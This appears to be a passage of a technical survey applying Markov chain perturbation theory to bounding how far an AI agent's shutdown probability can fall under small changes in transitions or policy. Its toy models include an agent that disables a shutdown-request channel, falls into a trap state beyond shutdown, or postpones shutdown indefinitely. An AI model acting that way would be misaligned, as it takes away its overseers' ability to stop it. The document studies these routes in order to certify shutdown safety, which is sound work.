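Passage times again explain the difference between the ring and the star. The average time to cross the ring grows with its size, while on the star any state is at most two moves from any other. Adding states to a model of an agent therefore need not make the condition number worse. The effect depends on whether the agent keeps returning to a common state or can wander far from it.

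### The group inverse of an absorbing chain

Return now to the original chain, in which Off and Trap are absorbing. In block form, with the working states first and R defined as in the section on derivatives,

A = [[I − Q, −R], [0, 0]].

Its group inverse is

A# = [[N, −N²R], [0, 0]].

To check this, multiply the two matrices in either order. Both products are

AA# = A#A = [[I, −NR], [0, 0]],

and multiplying this by A or by A# gives back the same matrix, so all three conditions hold. Subtracting from the identity matrix gives

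I − AA# = [[0, NR], [0, I]].

The group inverse A# yields the two basic quantities of an absorbing chain. Its upper left block gives the expected visits to working states, and the upper right block of I − AA# gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state. Meyer proved both facts in 1975, as Ewald, Humpherys and West note in *The Analysis of Discrete Transient Events in Markov Games*. They also point out that replacing the block −N²R with zeros would not give the group inverse. The resulting matrix satisfies the first two conditions but does not commute with A.

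The block −N²R has a meaning of its own. Since N²R = N(NR), its entry for working state i and absorbing state k adds up the expected visits to each working state, weighted by the probability of ending in k from there. This is the expected number of working steps when only runs that end in k count. For the example,

N²R = [[102.956, 0.105], [3.058, 0.003]].

Runs that end in Off contribute 102.956 steps to the expected run length of 103.061 from W, and runs that end in Trap contribute the other 0.105. The minus sign is consistent with reading A# as extra visits, since a chain that starts in W reaches Off later and so spends fewer steps there than a chain that starts in Off.

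### Why the stationary bounds do not apply directly

A chain with two absorbing states has more than one stationary distribution. The chain never leaves Off or Trap once it is there, so (0, 0, a, 1 − a) is stationary for every a between 0 and 1. If the chain starts in W, its distribution converges to (0, 0, h, f), but the equation πP = π does not determine h and f.

The exact formula also breaks down. For an absorbing chain, I − AA# takes the place of Π, and its rows differ from one another. Multiplying π′A = π′E by A# now gives

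π′ − π′(I − AA#) = π′EA#.

If the change leaves Off and Trap absorbing, π′ puts all its weight on those two states, and their rows of E are zero. Both sides of the equation are then 0, so it places no constraint on h.

Giving the absorbing states a small probability of exit does not solve the problem either. *Column Sums and the Conditioning of the Stationary Distribution* (Kirkland, 2010) shows that κ₃ can grow without limit as an irreducible chain approaches one with two ergodic sets. If Off and Trap each return to W with a small probability ε, the expected time to get from one to the other is 1/ε times the mean return time, so κ₃ is at least 1/(2ε).

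The theory does work when there is only one absorbing state. Suppose the agent in R never does anything irreversible, so that Trap disappears and the probability of complying is 0.98. The unique stationary distribution then puts all its weight on Off. For chains of this form, Kirkland finds that κ₃ is half the longest expected run length over all starting states. The bound 2κ₃δ is therefore δ times that run length, so the classical theory also gives the additive bound δτ. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (2024) proves related bounds for any nominal chain with a single ergodic set, and allows the perturbed chain to have more than one.

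This version also covers restarts, which the shutdown probability leaves out. If a system restarts itself from Off with probability ε per step, the long-run share of time it spends off is 1/(1 + ετ), which is below 1 by less than ετ. With τ = 103.06 and ε = 0.0001, the system is off 98.98% of the time. A developer who can accept brief restarts can therefore use this share, which responds smoothly to small changes.

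A small enough change also cannot create a trap in such a chain. Abbas and colleagues conjectured that if ‖EA#‖ is below 1, a chain with one ergodic set cannot become one with several, and they found no counterexample. For finite chains, the exact formula for π′ − π proves the conjecture. Suppose the perturbed chain had two stationary distributions. The formula would hold for both, and subtracting one equation from the other would give a nonzero vector v with v = vEA#. But if ‖EA#‖ is below 1, multiplying any nonzero vector by EA# shrinks the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so no such v exists. For continuous-time chains, *Ergodicity Coefficient and Perturbation Bounds for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Mitrophanov, 2005) gives a sufficient condition for the perturbed stationary distribution to be unique.

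These results don't help an agent that already has some chance of ending in a trap. For that case we need the restart chain.

### From the restart chain back to shutdown

One cycle of the restart chain consists of an average of τ working steps followed by one step in an absorbing state. That state is Off with probability h and Trap with probability f. The long-run shares are therefore

π_Off = h/(1 + τ) and π_Trap = f/(1 + τ),

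and it follows that

h = π_Off/(π_Off + π_Trap).

The shutdown probability is thus a ratio of two stationary probabilities, and classical bounds limit the change in each. But the two states together have only 1/(1 + τ) of the total stationary probability, which is 0.00961 in the example, so a change that is negligible relative to 1 can be large relative to their combined probability.

Suppose no stationary probability changes by more than 2κδ. In the worst case π_Off falls by that much and π_Trap rises by the same amount. Their sum stays the same, so

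h − h′ ≤ 2κδ(1 + τ).

With κ₃ = 0.971, τ = 103.06 and δ = 0.001, the stationary probabilities can change by at most 0.00194, but the bound on the loss of shutdown probability is 0.202. The true loss is 0.0925 if a probability of 0.001 is shifted from W's self-loop to Trap. This shift raises π_Trap about a hundredfold, from 0.0000098 to 0.00099, while π_Off barely changes. The condition number correctly bounds the absolute change in each stationary probability, but the failure probability depends on the relative change in one of the smallest.

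Ipsen and Meyer draw the same distinction with a three-state chain. When they raise one transition probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, the stationary probability of one state grows by a factor of about 10,000, although its absolute change is no larger than the change in the matrix.

About half of the 0.202 comes from using a single condition number for the whole chain. The largest ratio of passage time to return time, 1.94, belongs to W, whose stationary probability does not appear in the formula for h. Cho and Meyer also give a bound for each state separately:

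|π′ⱼ − πⱼ| ≤ δ · πⱼ · max mᵢⱼ,

where the maximum is over all i ≠ j. For both Off and Trap, πⱼ times the longest passage time is exactly 1, so neither probability changes by more than 0.001. The bound on the loss becomes δ(1 + τ), or 0.104, which is almost the same as the additive bound of 0.103.

Restarting less often weakens the bound. If Off and Trap return to W with probability ε per step, a smaller ε raises their joint stationary probability, 1/(1 + ετ), but, as above, it also takes longer to get from one to the other. Their stationary probabilities may then change by up to δ/ε, and the bound on the loss becomes δ(τ + 1/ε). This is smallest when ε = 1, which is an immediate restart, and even then it is slightly larger than the bound from the direct argument.

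Run length thus enters through the conversion, while the condition number stays close to 1. If requests arrived once in a million steps instead of once in a hundred, κ₃ would still be about 0.99, because the chain would return to W just as fast, but the factor 1 + τ would rise to about a million. Anyone who computed only the condition number would wrongly conclude that the agent's shutdown probability was insensitive to small changes.

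A single condition number also does not account for where the change occurs. The same bound of 0.202 applies if R leaks 0.001 to Trap at the expense of Off, although the true loss is then 0.00102. The exact formula π′ − π = π′EA# accounts for the location because it multiplies each changed row by the perturbed chain's share of time in that state. Ipsen and Meyer use this to show that in a stable chain, small stationary probabilities have small relative changes when only the rows of low-probability states change. The leak at R leaves R's share at 0.0098, so π_Off and π_Trap can change by at most 0.0098 × 0.001. Dividing by 0.00961 gives a bound of 0.00102, equal to the true loss. Bounds for individual matrix entries, such as those in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014), retain even more of this detail.

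### Smaller changes do not make the bound tighter

Abbas and colleagues show that the bound given by a condition number generally stays inaccurate in relative terms even as the change shrinks. They fix a direction of change and scale its size by a factor θ. As θ tends to 0, the bound and the true change shrink at the same rate, so the relative error of the bound tends to a fixed value, usually above zero.

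For very small δ, the converted bound is 202δ for both leaks. The true loss is about 102δ for the leak at W and 1.02δ for the leak at R, so the bound is too large by factors of about 2 and 198. If better measurements reduce δ by a factor of ten, the bound also falls by a factor of ten, but it remains too large by the same factors.

They propose an alternative that does become accurate. Substituting the exact formula into itself K times expresses π′ as a series in powers of EA#, starting from the known π. If one computes the terms up to power K and bounds only the remainder, the relative error shrinks in proportion to θᴷ. However, this requires E itself, not just its size, and someone who knows E knows the perturbed chain and can usually compute h′ directly. The series is useful for studying many sizes of the same change, or when the chain is too large to solve again each time. It cannot replace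 a condition number when the developer has only an upper limit on δ.

### Recent work on stationary distributions

Later research has mostly continued to study the stationary distribution. *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (2024), a survey, traces the subject from general matrix theory to queues and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples by running a chain that has the desired stationary distribution. There, the perturbed chain is often an approximation that takes less computation than the ideal one. According to *Second-order perturbation bounds for Gibbs samplers under strong spatial mixing* (2026), classical bounds generally multiply the largest one-step change by a measure of how long the chain takes to settle. A chain with both a shutdown state and a trap state never settles in this sense, because where it ends up can depend on where it started.

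*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same theory to language models. It uses the exact formula, with ‖A#‖ as the condition number, to compare the stationary distribution for a network of agents with that of a reference chain. The reference chain is irreducible, so the question of a second absorbing state does not arise.

### Condition numbers for reaching a state

The multiplier that Su and Rosenblum derive from the first-order formula is a condition number for the probability of reaching a chosen set of states, so it needs no restart chain. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply perturbation theory to quantitative verification, the automatic checking of probabilities such as the chance that a protocol fails. They replace the nonzero entries in one or more rows of the transition matrix with variables. The condition number is the largest possible ratio of the change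 in the probability to the size of the change in the row, in the limit as the permitted change shrinks to zero. The size of the change in the row is the sum of absolute differences, as in ‖E‖.

When several rows can change, each has its own condition number. The estimated change is the sum, over the rows, of each row's condition number times the size of the change in that row. This estimate is provably the same whether the rows vary independently or in fixed proportions.

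For row R of the four-state example, the method gives a condition number of 0.51, or 1.02 per unit of total variation distance. This agrees with the loss of 0.00102 for a leak of 0.001. The restart chain gave a bound about 200 times as large because the bound had to cover changes in every row and its condition number measured the sensitivity of the wrong quantity.

Their experiments show how accurate such estimates are for small changes. In the network-address protocol, the nominal probability of avoiding a clash is 0.999024, and the condition number is 0.0078. When the probability of receiving a reply to each message falls from 0.75 to 0.749, or rises to 0.752, the actual and estimated changes agree to six decimal places. For the frog, the condition number is 0.3125. When the probability that the frog jumps from the first rock to the third falls by 0.002, and the probability that it stays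 on the first rises by the same amount, the probability of success rises by 0.000627, about half the estimated maximum of 0.00125.

Larger changes in the protocol reveal the weakness of the approach. The model assumes that the new device picks an occupied address with probability 0.2. It causes a clash if all four messages go unanswered, and otherwise it tries again. With reply probability 1 − q, the probability of avoiding a clash is

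0.8/(0.8 + 0.2q⁴).

If the reply probability drops from 0.75 to 0.5, the condition number predicts a fall of 0.0039. The actual fall is 0.0144, nearly four times as much, because the chance that all four messages go unanswered grows with the fourth power of q. Su and Rosenblum say that their condition numbers predict the range of results adequately but not rigorously. An asymptotic bound doesn't show how small a change must be for the estimate to be safe unless the error is also bounded.

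Row W of the four-state example is a more serious case. Its two nonzero entries lead to W and R, which have the same shutdown probability, so the row's condition number is 0. Yet if requests stop arriving, the transition probability from W to R drops from 0.01 to 0, and the shutdown probability falls from 0.999 to 0, even though the row has changed by only 0.01 in total variation distance. The additive bound for this change is 1.02, which is too large to guarantee anything but does indicate the danger. The condition number also omits a leak from W to Trap, because that transition has probability 0 in the nominal chain and the method gives it no variable. Adding one raises the row's condition number from 0 to 51, or 102 per unit of total variation distance.

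## Bounds on relative change, and new routes past shutdown

A condition number limits the absolute change in a probability, but for a small failure probability the relative change matters more. In the four-state example, the agent fails in about one of every 980 runs. If f doubles, h falls only from 0.99898 to 0.99796, but a developer who runs the agent a million times should expect about 2,040 failures instead of 1,020.

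The additive bound δτ can rule out a doubling of the failure probability f only when δτ is smaller than f. In the example, this requires a row change δ below 0.0000099. For an agent with the same expected run length that fails once in a million runs, δ would have to be below about 10⁻⁸. So the safer an agent was in testing, the smaller the change must be for the additive bound to rule out a doubling. A bound on the ratio f′/f, where f′ is the failure probability of the perturbed chain, does not have this problem.

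### Exit probabilities as a ratio of sums

The ratio bound comes from a formula in Freidlin and Wentzell's *Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems* (1984). Take a chain with m working states and draw one arrow from each of them to a possible next state. If the arrows form no loop, then following them from any working state leads out of the working states, either to shutdown or to a trap. The weight of such a loop-free graph is the product of the m transition probabilities on its arrows. For a chain that starts in working state i, the probability of leaving the working states through state t is

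(total weight of the loop-free graphs whose arrows lead from i to t) / (total weight of all loop-free graphs).

The four-state example has only two loop-free graphs with positive weight.

| Arrow from W | Arrow from R | Weight | W leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| to R | to Off | 0.01 × 0.979 = 0.00979 | Off |
| to R | to Trap | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 | Trap |

An arrow from W to itself is a loop, and so is the pair of arrows from W to R and from R to W. The total weight is 0.0098, so h = 0.00979/0.0098 = 0.99898, as before. This total is also the determinant of I − Q, the divisor in the formula for N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

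To see why the formula holds, suppose each working state has a stack of cards, each naming a next state drawn at random from that state's row of the transition matrix. The top cards act as arrows. Whenever they form a loop, we discard the cards on that loop and expose the ones beneath. A run of the chain does the same as it follows the top cards, since it completes a loop each time it returns to a state. It therefore exits where the final, loop-free arrows lead. The newly exposed cards are independent draws, and the order in which we discard the loops does not matter. So the final arrows are distributed like one independent draw per state, given that the draws form no loop, which is what the formula expresses.

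Two papers that use the formula misprint it. Solan and Vieille (2018) print the fraction upside down in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, though they use it correctly in their proof. As printed, it would make the probability of ending in the trap 980 in the example. Chatterjee omits the no-loop condition from the numerator. For a run that starts in R, the numerator then includes the graph in which R leads to Off and W leads to itself, and the shutdown "probability" is 99.9. Neither error affects the papers' theorems.

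A similar ratio gives the expected run length. The denominator is the same, but each graph in the numerator leaves one working state without an arrow, so its weight has only m − 1 factors. For a run starting from W, the graphs with no arrow from W have a total weight of 1, because R's arrow may go to any other state. The graph with no arrow from R, in which W leads to R, has weight 0.01, so τ = 1.01/0.0098 = 103.06.

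### A bound without the run length

Suppose that every transition probability from a working state to a different state changes by a factor between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. Each weight is a product of m such probabilities, so it changes by a factor of at most (1 + ε)ᵐ in either direction. The same is true of any sum of weights, because no weight is negative. In the worst case the numerator rises by this factor and the denominator falls by it, so

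f′ ≤ (1 + ε)²ᵐ f.

The bound contains neither τ nor a condition number. Self-loops do not appear in it either, because no loop-free graph contains one.

Comparing trap graphs directly with shutdown graphs gives a sharper version. The odds of failure, f/h, equal the total weight of the graphs that lead from the start to a trap divided by the total weight of those that lead to shutdown. If the transitions out of working state i change by factors between aᵢ and bᵢ, then

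f′/h′ ≤ (f/h) × (b₁/a₁) × … × (bₘ/aₘ).

A row contributes a factor of 1 if it does not change, or if all its transitions to other states change in the same proportion. A proportional change alters how long the agent stays in that state but not where it goes next. In the example, W has only one transition to another state, so its factor is always 1.

The table compares the limits on the failure probability when every transition in the example changes by up to 10%. Before the change, the failure probability is 0.00102.

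| Method | Limit on f′ |
|---|---|
| Additive bound with separate row changes | 0.105 |
| (1 + ε)²ᵐ with m = 2 | 0.00149 |
| Row-by-row factors | 0.00123 |
| True worst case | 0.00112 |

The additive bound is about a hundred times too high because it allows for some probability of moving directly from W to the trap. The relative bounds exclude this because that transition originally has probability zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero.

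The relative bound is also much tighter than the additive bound on the symmetric walk. A drift of 0.0001 changes each transition probability by a factor of 1.0002. With 99 working states, the odds of failure can rise by a factor of at most 1.0404, so the shutdown probability falls by at most 0.0099. The true loss was 0.005, and the additive bound was 0.25.

The bound loosens as the number of working states, m, grows, because m is in the exponent. The next table shows the largest relative change ε for which (1 + ε)²ᵐ stays below 2, so that f cannot double.

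| Working states that change | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.0035 |
| 10,000 | 0.000035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000035 |

The walk shows that some dependence on m is unavoidable. If every step toward the trap becomes more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, with ε small, and every step toward shutdown becomes less likely by about the same factor, the odds of failure starting from the middle rise by a factor of about (1 + ε)ᵐ⁺¹. If a model counts an agent's memory as part of its state, m can be enormous, and the bound is then useful only if the change affects few rows or the modeller can justify merging most of the states.

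### Relative accuracy in computation

Bounds of this kind were first used to analyse rounding errors. In *Entrywise perturbation theory and error analysis for Markov chains*, O'Cinneide (1993) studied a variant of Gaussian elimination that Grassmann, Taksar and Heyman had introduced in 1985 for computing stationary distributions. He proved that the algorithm is stable and the problem well-conditioned when one measures the relative error in each entry. Small relative changes in a chain's transition probabilities can therefore have only a small effect on its stationary distribution, even if its classical condition number is enormous.

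If no entry in the transition matrix of an n-state chain changes by more than a fraction η, Abbas and colleagues quote a limit of 2nη on the relative change in each stationary probability, up to terms of order η². Thiede and colleagues restate the result for changes of any size, with the largest ratio between old and new entries raised to the power n. That exponent is too small for chains of three or more states. Freidlin and Wentzell's formula for stationary probabilities uses graphs with n − 1 arrows, which gives an exponent of 2(n − 1).

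A chain with three states in a row is enough to check this. It moves right with probability 0.1, moves left with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays put. Multiplying both leftward probabilities by 1.1 and dividing both rightward ones by 1.1 raises the stationary probability of the leftmost state by a factor of 1.461, which is above 1.1³ = 1.331 but below 1.1⁴ = 1.464.

Alfa, Xue and Ye (2002), in *Entrywise perturbation theory for diagonally dominant M-matrices with applications*, prove a similar result for a class of matrices that includes I − Q. If the off-diagonal entries and the row sums have small relative errors, so does every entry of the inverse, and the bound again doesn't involve a condition number. The row sums of I − Q are the probabilities of leaving the working states in one step, and its inverse, N, gives the expected visits. Small relative errors in all the transition probabilities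 out of the working states therefore cause only small relative errors in the expected visits.

These results imply that adding up the positive terms that make up a small failure probability f gives a more accurate value than subtracting h from 1. If f is 10⁻¹² and the computer stores h to 16 digits, the subtraction gives only about four correct digits of f, while the sum keeps nearly all 16.

### From one chain to every strategy

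Chatterjee extends the relative bound to a much wider class of goals. A parity objective depends only on which states the process visits infinitely often, and ending up in the shutdown state is a simple example. Suppose two Markov chains have the same support and the same set S of states, and their transition probabilities differ by factors of at most 1 + ε. Then for any parity objective, the probabilities of achieving it differ by at most

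(1 + ε)^(2|S|) − 1,

where |S| is the number of states.

The proof must handle chains that never exit. Chatterjee gives each state an absorbing copy, which the chain enters with a small probability at every step. The Freidlin–Wentzell formula then applies, and the resulting bound does not depend on that probability, so it still holds as the probability shrinks to zero.

When failures are rare, the result is much weaker stated as a difference than as a ratio. With four states and ε = 0.1, the bound on the difference is 1.14, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The ratio bound still implies that f is below 0.0015.

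Chatterjee also converts an absolute change d into a relative one by dividing it by η, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal chain. This can understate the change when a probability falls. Going from 0.001 to 0.0005 is a change by a factor of 2, but d/η gives a factor of only 1.5. The correct divisor is η − d, which the paper's appendix uses in one example.

The more striking result concerns strategies. Suppose a developer uses a model of the environment to compute a policy that makes shutdown as likely as possible, and the policy picks one fixed action in each state. If the real transition probabilities have the same support and differ from the model's by at most

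(η/2) × ((1 + γ/2)^(1/(2|S|)) − 1),

then the policy's shutdown probability is within γ of the best achievable in the real environment. This holds even if an opponent chooses the actions in some of the states. The η/2 at the front is small enough to make up for the faulty conversion.

For 100 states and γ = 0.01, the tolerance is 0.0000125 times η. If the smallest positive transition probability is 0.001, no entry may be off by more than 1.25 × 10⁻⁸.

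This is strict, but the additive bound cannot easily replace it. Showing that no other policy does much better in the real environment requires a bound on how much every other policy could gain from the change, and some of those policies may keep the agent working almost indefinitely. A bound that does not depend on run length covers them all. However, the theorem does not help with an agent whose policy maximises some other reward, because such a policy need not make shutdown likely in the first place.

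### Relative accuracy only where it matters

A chain may contain transitions so rare that even a large relative change in their probabilities has no noticeable effect. Solan and Vieille therefore require relative accuracy only for frequent transitions. Their theorems are for irreducible chains, so for shutdown we apply them to the restart chain.

The long-run frequency of a transition is the share of time the chain spends in its starting state times the transition probability. Each group of states has a total frequency of transitions leaving it, and ζ is the smallest of these totals. Solan and Vieille call two chains close if every transition whose frequency is at least εζ, before or after the change, has its probability changed by at most a fraction β. Both frequencies use the nominal chain's shares of time. Rarer transitions may change by any factor, and may even appear or disappear.

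Their example is a chain that returns to state 1 every other step. In between, it visits state 3 with a small probability p and state 2 otherwise. Adding a transition from 3 to 2 with probability x makes O'Cinneide's bound infinite. A bound based on passage times limits the relative change in the stationary probability of state 3 to about x/p, which grows as state 3 becomes rarer. The true relative change is only about xp/2. With p = 0.01 and x = 0.001, the passage-time bound is 0.1 and the true relative change is 0.000005.

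If β and ε are small enough, each stationary probability changes by at most a fraction 18βL, and the probability of leaving any set of states through a given exit changes by less than 12βL. The constant L limits the number of graphs in the Freidlin–Wentzell formula:

L = Σₙ C(|S|, n) · n^|S|, for n from 1 to |S| − 1,

where C(|S|, n) is the number of ways to choose n states. It is 27 for three states, 424 for four and about 1.3 × 10¹¹ for ten. With ten states, 12βL is below 1 only if β is below 6 × 10⁻¹³.

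The new routes that the theorem permits are even rarer. In the example's restart chain, the group with the smallest outflow is Trap alone, so ζ is the frequency of failures, about one in 100,000 steps. For β = 0.0001, the theorem requires ε to be below 10⁻⁹, and a new transition from W to Trap then counts as negligible only if its probability is below about 10⁻¹⁴. In fact, a transition with probability 10⁻⁷ would raise f by only 1%. So a developer can learn from the theorem to compare a new route with the existing flow of failures, but the theorem's constants are far too large to certify anything.

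### One sensitivity for each transition

Thiede, Van Koten and Weare obtain usable constants by treating each transition separately. Consider moving a little probability from state i's self-loop to the transition from i to j. Thiede and colleagues calculate how fast the logarithm of each stationary probability changes. The gap between the largest and smallest of these rates, over all states, is exactly

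1 / Pᵢ(hit j before returning to i).

An extra direct route from i to j makes little difference if the chain already gets from i to j easily by other routes, but it is a large relative addition if the chain hardly ever gets there.

In the restart chain, the odds of failure f/h equal π_Trap/π_Off. The log-odds are therefore the difference between the logarithms of two stationary probabilities, and the gap bounds how fast that difference can change. The next table lists the sensitivities for the example and the actual rate of change in the log-odds for a run from W.

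| Transition | Probability of hitting the destination before returning | Sensitivity | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W to R | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| W to Off | 0.00979 | 102 | 102 |
| W to Trap | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| R to W | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R to Off | 0.979 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| R to Trap | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is exact in this example for transitions into Off or Trap. It overstates the effect of changing the two transitions between working states, because W and R have the same shutdown probability. Inverting one matrix, plus a little extra computation, gives all the sensitivities of a chain.

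These rates apply to very small changes. For larger ones, Thiede and colleagues use a matrix S whose entries are no larger than those of either chain. (If an entry is known only to within some error, S can contain the lowest value it might have.) They replace the hitting probability with Qᵢⱼ(S), the probability of hitting j before returning to i when the chain may use only the probability that S guarantees and stops if it draws from the rest. Adding up the effects along the way from the old matrix to the new one gives a true upper limit. For a new transition from i to j with probability x, taken from i's self-loop, the odds of failure rise by a factor of at most

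1 + x/Qᵢⱼ(S).

For a leak of 0.001 from W to Trap, Qᵢⱼ(S) is 0.00001 and the factor is 101. The odds of failure rise from 0.00102 to 0.1032, so f′ is 0.0935, which is exactly the true value.

Thiede and colleagues show that no bound of this form can have sensitivities less than half as large as theirs. They test their method on a particle that moves around a ring of states with two valleys and two peaks. The particle rarely crosses from one valley to the other, and all eight classical condition numbers grow exponentially with the number of states. But the sensitivity of a transition between neighbouring states never exceeds about 7.4. The sensitivity is large only for a direct jump from deep in a valley to a state the particle seldom visits.

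The method fails if S no longer connects all the states. For example, if testing cannot rule out that the agent's route to Trap has probability 0, then Qᵢⱼ(S) is 0 for the transition from W to Trap and the limit is infinite. A developer who only needs an upper limit on failures can avoid this by starting from a pessimistic nominal chain, in which the route to Trap has the highest probability consistent with the evidence.

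### Transitions that were not there before

Relative bounds that depend only on the size of the relative change require the two chains to have the same support, because adding or removing a transition changes its probability by an infinite factor. Chatterjee uses the two-state chain described earlier, with its jump from 0 to 1, to show that the theorem on parity objectives fails without this condition, even for Markov chains.

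Chatterjee argues that the condition is often realistic, because someone who models a reactive system typically knows which variables can change in a given state and has to estimate only the probabilities. This is plausible for a hardware controller or a communication protocol, where a written specification lists the possible transitions. It is much less plausible for an AI agent that gains access to a new tool, or to a server that was absent from the test environment, since nobody has a complete list of what the agent could do with it.

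The condition is also very strong when testing has revealed no failures. If the nominal chain has no route to a trap, then f = 0 for that chain and for every chain with the same support. The relative bound then implies perfect safety, but only because the developer has assumed that no route to a trap exists.

In the four-state example, suppose that W (ordinary work) can now move directly to Trap with probability x, taken from its self-loop. The bound (1 + ε)²ᵐ f is then infinite for any positive x. The next table compares the true failure probability with the additive bound, f + 102.04x.

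| Probability x of the new transition | True f′ | Additive limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00103 | 0.00103 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00112 | 0.00112 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00204 | 0.00204 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0111 | 0.0112 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0935 | 0.1031 |

The additive bound is almost exact here because the change opens a new route past shutdown. It was a hundred times too high for proportional changes because it also covers new routes, which proportional changes cannot create.

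This suggests using each bound for the kind of change it handles well. First let the existing transitions change by factors of at most 1 + ε. The failure probability rises to at most (1 + ε)²ᵐ f, and by the graph formula for run length, τ rises to at most (1 + ε)²ᵐ⁻¹ τ. Then let new transitions take up to x of the probability in each row. Applying the additive bound to this second step gives

f′ ≤ (1 + ε)²ᵐ f + x(1 + ε)²ᵐ⁻¹ τ.

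With ε = 0.01 and x = 10⁻⁵, the limit for the example is 0.0021, and each term contributes half. The developer needs separate evidence that the known probabilities are accurate to within 1% and that all unknown routes together have a probability of at most one in 100,000 per step.

The second requirement tightens as agents become safer or run for longer, because new routes begin to dominate once x exceeds about f/τ. For an agent that works for 10,000 steps on average (τ) and fails once in a million runs (f), that threshold is one in ten billion per step.

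### When every way out is rare

The same ratio explains why some chains are hard to certify even when no new route appears. If an agent has one working state, and at each step it shuts down with probability 10⁻⁶ and falls into a trap with probability 10⁻⁹, its failure probability is about 0.001. Raising the trap probability by 10⁻⁵ increases the failure probability to about 0.91. The row of transition probabilities has hardly changed in absolute terms, but the trap has gone from a thousandth as likely as shutdown to ten times as likely.

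An example from Solan and Vieille shows the same effect in a stationary distribution. A chain alternates between two states, but at each step it has a tiny probability of entering a third state, which it also leaves with a tiny probability. The long-run share of time in the third state depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. If the probability of leaving is 10⁻⁶, raising the probability of entering from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ raises that share from 0.001 to 0.999.

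*Blockwise Perturbation Theory for Markov Chains* (1998) deals with this situation by grouping the states. It covers chains whose groups are almost disconnected from one another, and chains that almost never return to some of their states. A change to the matrix that is small in the ordinary sense can cause large relative changes in the stationary probabilities of these chains, but not if the change in each block of the matrix is small relative to that block. For an agent that seldom leaves its working states, the block that matters contains the exit probabilities. In the one-state example, if both exit probabilities are accurate to within 1%, the failure probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.0201, even though the agent runs for about a million steps.

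## When the policy changes

The bounds so far start from a change in transition probabilities, whatever its cause. Fine-tuning an agent changes its policy but may leave the environment the same. Developers can often compute the action probabilities of the old and new policies in any state they choose, which makes the distance between the policies easier to measure than the distance between the transition matrices.

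### From policy distance to row change

Let π and π′ now be the old and new policies, and let αₛ be the total variation distance between their action distributions in state s. For any set B of next states, the probability of landing in B from s changes by

Σₐ (π′(a | s) − π(a | s)) · T(B | s, a),

where T(B | s, a) is the probability that action a leads into B. The positive differences in action probability add up to αₛ and the negative ones to −αₛ, while T(B | s, a) always lies between 0 and 1. The whole sum therefore lies between −αₛ and αₛ, so the row for s changes by at most αₛ. The additive bound becomes

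h − h′ ≤ Σₛ N(s) αₛ,

where N(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the old policy.

The row may change by less than αₛ. In state W of the four-state example, requests arrive whatever the agent does, so its policy there could change completely without affecting the row. In state R, each action leads to a different state, so the row changes by exactly α_R and the loss is at most 1.02 α_R. If the agent could also disable the request channel during ordinary work, the bound would also include the term 102 α_W.

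An agent can take a very long time to reach shutdown even when there are few states. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe a corridor in which two actions lead back and one leads forward. An agent that picks actions at random needs around 10¹⁵ steps to reach the far end of a corridor with about 50 states. If the far end were the shutdown state, the bound would be uninformative for any uniform policy distance above about 10⁻¹⁵.

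### The performance difference lemma

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to earn more reward, has its own exact formula for comparing two policies. To apply it to shutdown, give the agent a reward of 1 for reaching Off and nothing otherwise, so that its expected reward is h. The advantage of action a in state s is the change in shutdown probability from taking a once and following the old policy afterwards:

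A(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) hₛ′ − hₛ.

Now follow a run of the new policy and keep track of the old policy's h at the current state. This number starts at h and ends at 1 in Off or 0 in a trap, so its expected total change is h′ − h. Its expected change on each visit to s is the average advantage of the new policy's actions there. Therefore

h′ − h = Σₛ N′(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a),

where N′(s) counts expected visits under the new policy. Kakade and Langford proved this result, the performance difference lemma, for discounted rewards, which shrink by a factor γ with each step of delay. The exact formula derived earlier for h′ − h combines old visits with new shutdown probabilities, whereas the lemma combines new visits with old shutdown probabilities. *Approximate Planning*, a set of course notes, lists versions of the lemma for a change in the policy, in the environment or in both.

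Kakade and Langford point out a "measure mismatch" here. A developer collects data in the states the old policy visits, but the lemma weights advantages by how often the new policy visits each state. The new policy may do most of its damage in states the old one rarely reached.

The argument also requires every run to end, but a new policy can postpone shutdown forever. In state R, complying has an advantage of 0.00102 and disabling the channel has an advantage of −0.99898. Going back to work has an advantage of exactly 0, since the old policy would almost certainly comply with the next request. A new policy that always goes back to work therefore has zero advantage at every step, yet it never shuts down, and h falls from 0.999 to 0. Each postponement has zero advantage because the calculation assumes that the agent will return to its old policy afterwards.

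Discounting removes this problem, because anything the agent postpones forever is worth nothing. A deadline also removes it. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives a version of the lemma for a fixed number of steps, in which the advantage also depends on how many steps remain. In that version, going back to work with one step left has an advantage of −0.979.

### First-order estimates with a guaranteed error

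Replacing N′ with N in the lemma gives an estimate that needs only the old policy's visits. It is the same first-order approximation as before, and its weakness was the lack of a limit on the error. The exact formula supplies one. If traps stay traps,

h′ − h = N E h + N E (h′ − h).

The estimate is N E h. Let α be the largest policy distance in any state and τ the longest expected run length from any starting state. Every entry of h′ − h is at most ατ in absolute value, so any two entries differ by at most 2ατ. Each row of E moves at most α of probability among these entries, and a run makes at most τ visits on average. The error is therefore at most 2(ατ)².

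For the leak of 0.001 from W's self-loop to Trap, the estimate was off by 0.0094, within the limit of 0.0212. The gain over the additive bound is greater when a change mostly moves probability between states with similar h. For the symmetric walk with 99 working states and a drift of 0.00001, the estimated loss is 0.0005 with an error of at most 0.00125, so the loss is at most 0.00175. The additive bound gives 0.025.

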